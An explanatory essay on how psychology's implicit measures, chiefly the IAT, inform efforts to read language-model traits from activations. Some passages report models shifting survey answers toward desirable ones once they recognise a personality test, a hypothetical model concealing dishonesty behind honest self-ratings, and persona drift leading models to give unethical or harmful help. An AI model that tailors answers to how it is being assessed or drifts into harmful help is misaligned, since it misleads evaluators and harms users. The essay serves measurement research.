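# Implicit and Explicit Measures in Psychology as a Precedent for Reading AI Character from Activations

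## Measuring a trait by asking and without asking

Psychologists learn most of what they know about people's attitudes and personalities by asking. In a questionnaire, which is an explicit measure or self-report, respondents mark how well each statement fits them, and the researcher adds up the marks. With an indirect measure, the researcher infers the attitude or trait without asking about it, from something such as how fast a person presses a key. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task introduced in 1998.

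Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now measure traits in two similar ways. They can give a model a personality questionnaire and take its answers at face value, or they can estimate its traits from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Psychologists have more than twenty-five years of experience with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and many of the problems they encountered would affect any score that measures a trait indirectly.

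Asking people about their own traits can mislead because they may want to look good, or may not know the answer. Psychologists call the wish to look good social desirability bias. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Edwards introduced the idea in 1953 as a relation between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it. Later psychologists wrote scales to detect it. One item on the Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960 reads "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Hardly anyone can honestly agree with that, so a respondent who agrees with many such items is probably trying to look good.

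Language models also give socially desirable answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality survey with over 90% accuracy from as few as five random items of a Big Five questionnaire (the standard inventory of five broad personality traits). The more items GPT-4 saw at once, the further its answers shifted toward the desirable end, and larger and newer models shifted more. Some of this bias comes from the questionnaire's design. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), Okada, Furukawa and Bunji gave nine models invented personas with known trait profiles and compared the models' answers with those profiles. Ordinary rating scales produced a large bias. Making the model choose between two statements of about equal desirability greatly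 reduced the bias and still recovered most of the profile, although this format also relies on self-report.

Ignorance is harder to design around, and asking a language model about itself adds another problem. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models and tracked the models' internal states with activation readouts (explained later in this section). At each turn they also asked a question that was kept out of the conversation history, such as how happy the model was right now from 0 to 9. Compared with an ordinary next message from the user, the question moved the internal reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the interruption seems to matter more than the topic.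 Either way, the model's rating describes a state that the question helped produce.

### From amnesia to a test against the clock

The idea of measuring what people cannot report came from research on memory. In the 1970s researchers noticed that patients with amnesia from Korsakoff syndrome got better at difficult tasks with practice, though they could recall none of the practice. College students showed a milder form of the same effect. After casually looking over a list of words, they tended to complete a word fragment with a word from the list, even when they could not recall or recognize that word. By 1985 psychologists called this implicit memory. Within another decade, according to Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji's *The Implicit Revolution* (2017), psychologists were using the method to study attitudes and stereotypes.

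In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) defined an implicit attitude as a trace of past experience that a person cannot identify by introspection, or identifies wrongly, but that still affects how they judge something. They drew on Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who had argued that people have poor access to the causes of their own behavior. Psychologists had long used indirect measures to keep subjects from guessing the purpose of a study and adjusting to it. For that purpose, the measures were useful but optional. But if people cannot identify some of their attitudes by introspection, direct questions cannot reveal them, and indirect measures become necessary. Greenwald and Banaji also acknowledged that no existing instrument was good enough to measure how individuals differ in their implicit attitudes.

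A second, older motive was to get past concealment. Kurdi and Banaji (2022), in a later work also called *Implicit Social Cognition*, describe how Americans began to report fewer openly negative attitudes about race and gender toward the middle of the twentieth century. Psychologists could not tell whether the prejudice had faded or people had only become less willing to admit it. So from the start, the new instrument was meant both to get past concealment and to measure things that people did not know about themselves. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

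*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to every male face and "goodbye" to every female face. Names are then mixed in, with "hello" for male names and "goodbye" for female ones, and the task is still easy. Then the rule is reversed for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Most people expect to slow down badly, and the slowdown measures how strongly they associate male faces with male names. The same method can measure other associations by replacing faces and names with any two pairs of categories.

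Researchers hoped the IAT might resist attempts to make a good impression, and the first three experiments gave some support to that hope. Students readily reported on paper that they liked flowers better than insects, and the average effect was slightly larger on the paper measures (1.68 standard deviations) than on the IAT (1.50). On a more sensitive subject, Korean American and Japanese American students' feelings about each other's group, the average effect was 0.49 on paper and 0.99 on the IAT. For white students' feelings about Black and white Americans, it was 0.30 on paper and 1.13 on the IAT. In that last experiment, 19 of the 26 students reported indifference or a preference for Black people on a set of adjective ratings, but all but one of those 19 had IAT scores in the direction of a preference for white people.

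Concealment would produce this result, but so would an IAT that picked up something besides attitudes. Greenwald and his co-authors raised the possibility that the Black first names in the test were less familiar to white students than the white ones. They also noted that the students had answered anonymously and in private, which left them little reason to fool the experimenter, so any concealment may have been self-deception.

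### Inside the IAT

The 1998 test had five steps, but the version now in standard use has seven blocks of trials. *Same same, but different*, a study that compared several such tasks in healthy young adults, used a flower and insect version that is easy to follow. The table shows its layout, with "left" and "right" for the two response keys.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
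| 1, practice | 20 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2, practice | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3, combined practice | 20 | Flowers, good words | Insects, bad words |
| 4, combined test | 40 | Flowers, good words | Insects, bad words |
| 5, practice with sides switched | 20 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6, combined practice | 20 | Insects, good words | Flowers, bad words |
| 7, combined test | 40 | Insects, good words | Flowers, bad words |

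On each trial, a picture (a daisy, a wasp) or a word ("joyful", "ugly") appears in the middle of the screen, and the person presses the correct key as fast as they can. In the combined blocks, pictures and words strictly alternate, so the person has to keep both sorting rules in mind. No one asks them what they think of wasps. If they associate flowers with good things, blocks 3 and 4 feel almost like a single sorting rule, while blocks 6 and 7 feel like two rules to keep track of at once. Usually half the participants get the two arrangements in the opposite order, because whichever comes first tends to have a small advantage.

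A scoring rule then turns the key presses into one number, the D score. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) chose the rule in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* after trying several on tens of thousands of tests from a public website. The rule discards any response that took longer than ten seconds, and the whole record of anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for an honest attempt. It replaces the time of each wrong answer with the block's average time plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds. The D score is the difference between the average times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the response times.

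Take a person who averages 750 milliseconds when flowers share a key with good words, and 850 when insects do. The standard deviation of this person's response times is 250 milliseconds. Then

D = (850 − 750) / 250 = 0.40.

The person slows down by 0.40 of their own standard deviation. The gap is divided by the standard deviation because slow people show larger gaps in raw milliseconds whatever their attitudes. Someone who averages 1,500 and 1,700 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 500, has twice this person's gap but the same D of 0.40.

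In practice the researcher does this twice, once for the practice pair (blocks 3 and 6) and once for the test pair (blocks 4 and 7), and averages the results. Suppose the 100-millisecond gap above came from a gap of 150 milliseconds in the practice pair and 75 in the test pair, each with a standard deviation of 250. The quotients are 0.60 and 0.30, so the final D is 0.45. This differs from 0.40 because averaging gives the 20-trial blocks as much weight as the 40-trial blocks. The difference is small, but it shows that D depends on the scoring method, and a reasonable person could have chosen a different one.

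Anything that slows one pairing more than the other affects the score, whether or not it reflects an attitude. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends using only familiar categories whose members are easy to sort. If people have never heard of the things in one category, they sort them slowly, and the test makes it look as if they dislike them.

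The zero point is also in dispute. Defenders of the IAT read a D of zero on an attitude test as no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race IAT is about half a standard deviation higher, in which case the test overstates the share of people with an implicit preference for white people by about 30%. The defenders answer with a pooled analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, based on a theory of how a person's associations with self, group and value should balance. The theory implies that a certain line through the data passes through the origin only if a score of zero means no preference. The line missed the origin by 0.005 of a D unit, an impressive fit, but it is only as convincing as the theory.

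### Building an activation readout

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Activation readouts rely on the working assumption that a trait such as extraversion corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in this space, so that text from an outgoing speaker lands further along it than text from a reserved one.

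To find the direction, researchers need examples of both kinds, which they commonly get by instructing the model. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), one prompt tells the model that it is "an outgoing, energetic individual" and should answer in a lively and sociable tone. The opposite prompt describes a reserved, introspective individual and asks for a calm and concise manner. The researchers then collect the model's answers to the same neutral questions under each prompt.

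Some responses will fail to show the trait, so researchers often filter the responses. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and keeps a response only if a judge model scores it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait and at least 50 for making sense. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the recipe on a larger scale, to 240 traits such as "speculative" and "acerbic", and drops traits whose two sets of responses differed too little according to the judge.

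Next the researcher records the activations at one layer while the model produces these responses, and averages them separately for the outgoing and reserved responses. The trait direction is the outgoing average minus the reserved average. To score a new response, the researcher measures how far its activation lies along this direction, which is called projection.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation of the outgoing responses is (4, 3) and that of the reserved responses is (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4). Its length is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) scales its trait directions in the same way. Now a new response arrives with activation (2, 1). Its score is

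2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

By the same calculation, the outgoing average scores 4.8 and the reserved average −0.2. The midpoint is 2.3, so the new response, at 2.0, is mildly reserved relative to the two poles. A reader who took zero for neutral, as people do with D, would call it mildly outgoing because its score is positive. The zero of a projection depends on where the model's activations lie, so a raw score means little without the scores of the two poles. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* adds a neutral prompt to the two opposite ones, which gives the scale a third reference point.

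Researchers follow this recipe in different ways. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* takes the activation at the last token only, while *The Assistant Axis* averages over all tokens of the response. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model. Martorell and Bianchi instead choose, for each trait, the layer that best separates 40 held-out texts, and they divide each coordinate by its variance within the two sets so that coordinates that vary a lot count for less. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses characters with graded Big Five scores instead of opposite poles. It averages the activations of all characters who share a score and fits a straight line from activations to scores, to try to capture degrees of a trait as well as its presence.

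The wording of the opposite instructions is probably the most suspect of these choices. The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets of responses, not only the trait. If the prompt for the reserved speaker asks for concise answers, the resulting "extraversion" direction may partly track answer length, and a terse extravert would then score too low. This is similar to the IAT's problem with unfamiliar categories. The method also assumes that the pattern for acting outgoing on request matches the pattern for being outgoing unprompted, if a model has such a disposition.

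A readout resembles an implicit measure in that the researcher never asks about the trait and instead infers it by comparing two conditions they designed. It also resembles a brain scan, such as those researchers have tried to use for lie detection, in that the raw data are internal states of the system and someone must learn from labeled examples which pattern goes with which state.

### How psychologists judge a score

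A procedure can yield a number without measuring the trait it is meant to measure. Psychologists have standard checks for this, and almost all of them use correlation. A correlation, written r, is a measure of how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, through 0, where they have no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise together in a perfect straight line. The square of r gives the share of variance, which is how much of the difference between people on one score goes along with their differences on the other. An r of .50 therefore corresponds to a quarter of the variance.

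In the 1998 experiment on race, the IAT correlated with the questionnaires at .14 on average, which means they shared about 2% of their variance. Martorell and Bianchi found the same figure for language models. Even in the cases where a model's rating of its own state agreed to a statistically significant degree with the readout from before the question, the readout accounted for an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. In both fields, such a low figure could mean that the two measures track different things or that one of them is mostly noise.

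Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Psychologists check it in two ways. For test-retest reliability, they test the same people on two occasions and correlate the results. For internal consistency, they split a single test into parts, such as odd and even trials, and check whether the parts give similar results. A measure can do well on one check and poorly on the other. Greenwald and colleagues report that the IAT averages .80 for internal consistency but .50 across occasions, and they warn against diagnosing a person from one sitting. Retesting a readout requires new text, because running the same text through the same model twice gives practically the same activations.

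A reliable measure can still be wrong. A scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable, and so is a tape measure used to judge intelligence by head size. Validity concerns whether the score reflects the construct, the attribute the test is supposed to measure. There are several kinds of validity.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures that it ought to agree with. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji relied on this check to pick their scoring rule for the IAT. Height contributes to weight, so height should correlate more strongly with weight when measured with a ruler marked in half inches than with one marked in half feet. Likewise, they argued, if both self-report and the IAT reflect a person's associations, the better IAT score is the one that correlates more with self-report. Averaged over four tests, that correlation was .35 under the old rule and .44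 under the new one.

They also gave a counterexample. If a revised mathematics test suddenly correlates better with a vocabulary test, it probably contains more word problems and has become a worse test of mathematics. So a higher correlation is a sign of improvement only if it comes from the trait you meant to measure. They judged that the IAT was like the ruler, mainly because they could see no plausible way for the new rule to have let in something like impression management. That seems reasonable, though it depends on their not having been able to think of an alternative.

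A measure has discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other constructs. Martorell and Bianchi tested this for models' ratings of themselves, using readouts for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. A model's rating of its wellbeing, for example, should be more strongly associated with the wellbeing readout than with the other three. A rating was most strongly associated with its own readout in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, even when they took the readout after the question. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the association of the wellbeing rating was 0.77 with the interest readout and 0.10 with the wellbeing readout. The ratings may be vague or the readouts may be mislabeled, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The four readouts were not copies of one another, since their directions overlapped only partly.

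Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict behavior. Suppose people take a test of racial attitudes on Monday, and on Friday a researcher records how far they sit from a Black interviewer. If the scores correlate with the distances, the test has some predictive validity for that behavior. For a language model, the test might be a readout of sycophancy from its activations, and the behavior might be how often it agrees with a user's false claims.

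Incremental validity, or how much a measure improves on predictions from existing measures, is a stricter test, and it matters most when a measure is expensive or intrusive. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at .30 with seating distance and so accounts for 9% of the variance. If adding the IAT raises that to 11%, the IAT's incremental validity is two percentage points, even if it predicts seating distance respectably on its own. A researcher would have to decide whether that gain justifies ten more minutes in the laboratory. Researchers face the same decision about an activation readout if twenty sample conversations would have predicted the model's behavior nearly as well.

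### What "implicit" means

The word "implicit" has caused much confusion in this field. In 2021, Greenwald and colleagues distinguished two senses of it. In the procedural sense, a measure is implicit if it assesses something without asking about it. In the mental sense, an attitude is implicit if it works automatically or outside awareness. Greenwald and colleagues prefer the procedural sense because researchers can readily agree on whether a test asks a question but have trouble agreeing on how automatic a mental process is. De Houwer and colleagues had argued for the mental sense in 2009, using "implicit" as a synonym for "automatic".

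Either reading can apply without the other. People tend to like a thing more merely because they have seen it before, and psychologists often treat this as a model case of implicit cognition. But Corneille and Hütter (2020) point out in *Implicit?* that researchers usually demonstrate the effect by asking people how much they like the thing, so the measure is direct even though the process is supposedly unconscious.

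The IAT is the opposite case. Gawronski (2019), in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, reviews studies by Hahn and colleagues in which people predicted their scores on several IATs about different social groups before taking them. The predicted and actual patterns of scores correlated at a median of about .65. People could do this regardless of whether they had taken an IAT before or how much the researchers had told them about it. Their questionnaire answers about the same groups still showed the usual low correlations with the IAT. So they apparently had a fair idea of what the test would show, but reported a different attitude when asked. They may have been hiding a bias, or they may not have seen their gut reaction as part of their considered view.

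Visitors to the public IAT website are often surprised by their results, but Gawronski argues that this doesn't show they were unaware of their attitudes. The site attaches labels such as "slight preference" to ranges of scores by a convention that visitors don't share, so someone can know they feel warmer toward one group and still be surprised by the label. He allows that people may not know where such a reaction came from or how it affects their behavior. However, people can also lack insight into the origins of preferences they state openly, and he finds the evidence on unnoticed effects limited.

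The 1995 argument was that only an indirect measure can find an attitude that is beyond introspection. It does not follow that every attitude an indirect measure finds is beyond introspection, since such a measure may also find attitudes that people could report. Corneille and Hütter found even leading researchers making this inference. A 2019 review by Greenwald and Lai opens by discussing attitudes people may be unaware of, but ends by warning against equating "implicit" with "unconscious". Greenwald and Banaji admit to occasionally making the same mistake.

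Corneille and Hütter add a third meaning, in which an implicit attitude consists of mental associations rather than beliefs, and they recommend that researchers drop the word "implicit". They have a point that the procedural meaning, applied strictly, implies nothing about the mind, but that is also its advantage. A researcher who says "indirect measure" describes only a procedure and needs separate evidence for any claim about awareness, control or sincerity. Saying "implicit bias" can imply those claims without that evidence, and people may then be told that they have an unconscious prejudice because of a difference in how fast they pressed keys.

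The same slide can happen with language models. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes how AI researchers have adopted the labels "implicit" and "explicit" for tests of models. One such test adapts the IAT by prompting a model to pair words for men and women with words for career and home, without timing its responses. Morehouse and colleagues doubt that the labels fit. One reason is that the distinction matters in people because implicit associations are more automatic and harder to control than explicit ones. Changing the wording of a prompt doesn't create that difference in a language model.

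An activation readout is implicit in the procedural sense, since no one asks the model about the trait. Calling it implicit in the mental sense would need separate evidence, such as evidence that the model cannot report the state or cannot keep it from affecting its output. If a readout for dishonesty is high while the model rates itself as honest on a questionnaire, the model might be concealing something. The activation direction used for the readout might also partly track an evasive style, or answering the questionnaire might have changed the state being measured.

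## Repeated testing: how stable the scores are

People who take the IAT a second time often get a noticeably different score. Greenwald and Lai found an average correlation of .50 between scores from different sittings, based on 58 estimates. Consistency within a sitting averaged .80, based on 257 estimates. Most other indirect measures were less stable between sittings. Evaluative priming, in which a face appears just before a word that the person must sort as pleasant or unpleasant, averaged .26. A version of the IAT with one target category instead of two averaged .25.

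If two scores are equally noisy measures of the same thing, the correlation between them, without squaring, is the share of variance in each that comes from that thing. The IAT's test-retest correlation therefore implies that, of 100 parts of variance in scores on a given day, about 50 are still there at the next sitting. The internal consistency of .80 means that about 80 parts were systematic on the day, and the other 20 were noise from one trial to the next. That leaves 30 parts that were consistent within the sitting but did not last. They could come from a passing feeling about the groups in the test, tiredness, a sorting strategy, or the order of the blocks, which stays the same throughout a sitting but may differ at the next one. Greenwald and Lai point out that the 50 lasting parts can include any lasting difference between people that affects the score, not only attitude.

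Questionnaire scores are more stable over time than scores on implicit measures. In *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017) tested people repeatedly on self-concept, racial attitudes and political attitudes. Stability over time averaged .54 for the implicit measures and .75 for the matching explicit ones, though the two were about equally consistent within a session. This counts against a common assumption in the field that implicit measures reflect early experiences and explicit measures reflect recent ones. If that were true, the implicit scores should have been more stable.

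Test-retest reliability also depends on the attitude being measured. Axt and Roy (2024), in *Moderators of test-retest reliability in implicit and explicit attitudes*, compared repeated measures from a single session across 75 topics, with more than 35,000 people. Explicit measures were again more reliable, but the reliability of both kinds varied a lot by topic. It was higher for attitudes that people felt certain about, could call to mind easily, found distinctive or saw as part of who they are. Topics with low reliability over minutes also had low reliability over several weeks in a separate sample. Even on explicit measures, where people answer deliberately, responses sometimes shifted markedly within minutes.

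### From a correlation to a margin of error

A correlation describes a group, but someone who has just taken the test wants to know how far to trust one number. The usual tool is the standard error of measurement, which is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average they would get over many sittings:

SEm = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the test-retest reliability. The reasoning behind the formula is short. If a share r of the variance lasts, a share 1 − r does not. The unstable variance is therefore SD² × (1 − r), and taking the square root puts it back on the scale of the scores. With a standard deviation of 0.40 and a reliability of .50,

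SEm = 0.40 × √0.50 = 0.28.

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.55 in either direction. The person in the flower and insect example, with a D of 0.40, has an interval from about −0.15 to 0.95. Project Implicit, the public website that hosts the IAT, long treated 0.15 as a weak bias, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong. By those labels, this person might have anything from a weak preference for insects to a strong preference for flowers. Because both scores contain error, a change between two sittings would have to exceed about 0.78 before anyone could tell it from chance.

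To use the formula, a researcher must know r for the topic and assume that the test is equally precise for everyone, which is unlikely. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, avoided both requirements by bootstrapping. They drew responses at random from one person's test, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set was as large as the original. They then computed the score from the new set and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of those 2,000 scores estimates how much the result depends on which trials the person happened to get.

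They applied this to existing data from 23,413 Project Implicit visitors on six implicit measures (the IAT, two shortened or simplified variants of it, and three other tasks), covering race, politics and self-esteem. For the race IAT, they calculated intervals at each of the website's cut-offs.

| D score | Label on the website | 95% interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 | Moderate bias one way to moderate bias the other way |
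| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 | Weak bias the other way to moderate bias |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 | No bias to strong bias |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 | Moderate to strong bias |

Project Implicit has since changed its feedback. Cummins and Hussey estimate that distinguishing "no bias" from "weak bias" would require an interval no wider than 0.30, and the narrowest interval in the table is 0.58 wide.

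These intervals are still narrower than the ±0.55 from the formula, because bootstrapping can only resample trials that the person did, all in one sitting. With the internal consistency of .80 in place of .50, the formula gives ±0.35, very close to the ±0.33 that Cummins and Hussey found around a score of 0.35. Their interval therefore shows how much the score might have differed if the person had done another set of trials in the same sitting. Anyone who wants to know what the person is like in general needs the wider interval.

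The IAT was the best of the six tasks. Cummins and Hussey compared the tasks on a common scale from 0 to 1. Evaluative priming had narrower intervals than the IAT on that scale, typically 0.17 wide compared with 0.21. But the share of pairs of people whose scores differed detectably was 42 percentage points higher for the IAT. Priming scores bunch together, so even a narrow interval covers a large part of their range.

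Averaging a person's scores from four sittings halves the error if the errors are independent, so ±0.55 becomes ±0.28 and reliability rises from .50 to .80. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai, in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably*, recommend giving the same IAT several times. Psychologists have put more effort into shortening the tests, as Cummins and Hussey complain. They also warn that even an exceptionally precise score is weak evidence of which construct it measures.

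### Error, state or situation

Suppose a person's D score falls from 0.60 to 0.20 in a month. Researchers have defended three explanations for this kind of change. The attitude may have been stable and the test inaccurate at least once. The attitude itself may have changed, as a mood does. Or the score may have depended on where the person was and what they had recently seen, and had little to do with that person in particular.

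Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji's *Implicit attitude measures* (2001) was an early paper to argue that measurement error makes implicit attitudes look less stable than they are. They measured attitudes toward Black and white people on four occasions, two weeks apart, with three implicit measures and one questionnaire. They then fitted a latent variable model, which estimates one unobserved quantity from several imperfect measures and so separates what the measures share from the noise in each. With the noise removed, stability improved, and the three implicit measures shared a single underlying factor. Replication Index's *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019), a psychologist's blog article that discusses the same study, went further, finding that attitudes were stable over two months with no influence from context. This stability does little to support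 the IAT, though, because the analysis also found that all the measures, implicit and explicit, had low validity as measures of prejudice.

Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed the opposite in 2017 and called it the "bias of crowds". In the "wisdom of crowds", many people's poor guesses at the weight of an ox average out to a good one. Payne and his colleagues argued that implicit bias works similarly. How easily a biased association comes to mind depends partly on the person and partly on the surroundings, and the effect of the surroundings shows up clearly only when researchers average many people who share them.

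Their best evidence comes from a study on 18 college campuses that tested nine ways of reducing implicit bias. All nine worked on an immediate test, but none of the effects lasted to the follow-up, so the original researchers concluded that people had drifted back to their old attitudes. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) report in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that individuals had not drifted back. Their scores on the two occasions correlated at only .25, while the campus averages correlated at .72. When Payne and colleagues shuffled the students at random into made-up campuses, the correlation between averages fell to about .25, so averaging alone had not produced the .72. The .25 is low even for the IAT, probably in part because the study used a shortened test with 64 scored trials instead of 120.

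Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, replied that no new theory was necessary. If implicit bias is an ordinary individual trait and the test is very noisy, averaging scores will cancel the noise and reveal any real differences between groups, including differences that exist only because more biased people happen to cluster in some places. They wrote that the campus study's bias-of-crowds reasoning would also make implicit bias mainly a property of weekdays. To show this, they averaged Project Implicit scores by day of the week. Scores were highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and this pattern repeated with a correlation of .95, though the weekday accounted for about 0.01% of the variance in individual scores.

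Payne and his co-authors accepted nearly all of this and said it restated their own theory. They had meant that differences between places are more *reliable* than differences between people, which can be true even if the differences between places are much smaller. They didn't see the weekday result as a problem either, because if discrimination really were slightly more common on Sundays, a measure that predicted it would be useful. They compared the averages to radioactive decay, where nobody can predict which atom will decay next but the half-life is precise enough to date a fossil.

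The two sides agree on the statistics, so more simulations of the same kind won't settle much. Students stayed at the same campus between the two tests and weren't randomly assigned to it, so the data can't show whether a campus has a high average because of something on it, such as the Confederate monument that Payne and his co-authors use as an example, or because of who enrolls there. Following students who transfer would help separate these explanations. Payne and his co-authors also cite a finding that counties where slavery was more common in 1860 have higher average bias today. This suggests that the averages are meaningful, but both explanations predict it.

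Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) looked for the stable part of IAT performance by reanalyzing six data sets in which 2,036 people took the race IAT twice, at intervals from a few minutes to two years. They used models that estimate several processes from a person's correct and wrong key presses. The ability to find the correct key was fairly stable, at about .5. The estimated association between white people and good things had a stability of .32, and the one between Black people and bad things only .10. If the same holds for D scores, which depend mainly on speed, part of the IAT's modest stability comes from a general skill at the task.

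Elder and his co-authors then asked whether the associations had changed or the models had estimated them badly. They simulated answers from known values and checked whether the models could recover them. For the associations, the recovered values correlated with the originals at about .59, which was too low to rule out noise. In the largest data set, of 1,240 people, recovery was good, around .80, but stability was still between .10 and .14. The researchers took this as a sign that associations depend on context. But these people took both tests in a single browser session, so their surroundings probably changed little, and taking the first test may have affected the second.

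Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski had argued that self-reports are usually better instruments than implicit measures, partly because self-reports are more stable over time. In a 2025 exchange of letters, a critic named Moreau objected that stability matters for a trait but not for a passing state, and that implicit measures might catch subtle changes that questionnaires miss. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, agreed in principle but replied that researchers often use implicit measures to predict something later, such as behavior, which requires stable scores. Psychologists also have well-tested questionnaires for momentary states, and Corneille and Gawronski knew of no evidence that implicit measures capture states better.

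Their reply seems right to me, though incomplete. Random noise would also produce low stability, so low stability alone is not evidence that the IAT is sensitive to states. Someone who thinks the IAT measures a state has to show that the score rises and falls with something else, such as what the person has just seen or how they then behave.

Measurements of the brain itself are no more stable. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow while a person does a task, and researchers use these changes to infer which regions are active. In 2020, Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments in which people did the same task in the scanner more than once, and found an average reliability of about .40, a little below the IAT's. A task can activate the same region in almost everyone and still be useless for ranking them because, as with evaluative priming, people differ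 too little compared with the measurement error. So reading a system's internals directly does not guarantee a stable score.

### Testing a language model twice

An activation readout has one large advantage over both the IAT and the scanner. Identical text gives practically identical activations, so the trial noise that Cummins and Hussey measured largely disappears. Noise returns when the model writes the text, because a model normally picks its words partly at random and will answer the same question differently on different runs. The conversation is a larger source of variation. Asking the model to rate its own state just once is enough to shift a readout. Models' questionnaire scores are unstable too. GPT-4's answers to the same personality items changed with how many of them it saw at once.

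*The Assistant Axis* has the most detailed evidence on how a readout changes during a conversation. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions as themselves and as each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's normal behavior. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The reading is high when the model is close to its usual helpful persona and falls as it moves toward some other character.

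They then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The readings stayed in the normal range during coding and writing help but drifted far toward the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three AI systems played the user.

The drift depends heavily on what the user says. The researchers converted each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used those numbers to predict the reading for the model's next reply. The numbers explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the reading, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before, although each message also depends on the conversation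 that led up to it. In one case, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and the reading dropped. Several ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the normal range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier in the conversation, but after the reading recovered it refused half the time to help with a fake passport.

The situational explanation of people's unstable scores rests on campus averages, but with these models researchers can observe the score change with the situation, message by message. It is less clear that these changes reflect changes in the model's character. A conversation about grief differs from one about code in vocabulary and tone as well as persona, and the directions that separate the characters account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the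 content and wording of the replies.

One experiment suggests that the reading picks up more than the subject of the conversation. The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, took the reading, and then asked something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the opening moved the model from its usual persona, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between .39 and .52. But the axis measures only distance from the usual persona. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

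Averaging over many conversations makes readouts more stable, for the same reason that averaging over repeated tests helps with the IAT. If readings from single conversations have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent conversations has a standard error of 0.1. Testers can run a hundred conversations overnight, but few people would take a hundred IATs. Fifteen turns of one conversation share a user and a subject, so they are not independent, and averaging them reduces the error much less than averaging fifteen separate conversations.

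Averaging over more conversations reduces random error but not systematic error, which all the conversations share. Payne and his co-authors make the same point about the IAT. If an "extraversion" direction partly tracks the length of the answers, a thousand conversations will give a very precise measurement of extraversion and answer length mixed together.

An average also depends on which conversations go into it. A hundred coding sessions and a hundred therapy-like sessions each give a stable average, but the two averages differ. Neither is the model's true position, and a mean of the two depends on the proportions the tester chose. If a company wants to know how its model behaves with the public, it needs a sample that resembles the public's requests.

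Test-retest reliability in psychology is about whether people keep the same rank relative to one another, so a steady average does not establish it. The equivalent test for AI would be to score many models on two separate sets of conversations and see whether their ranking holds. This is hard because each model has its own activation space, so the raw numbers are not on a common scale. Versions of a single model with slightly different training would be easier to compare.

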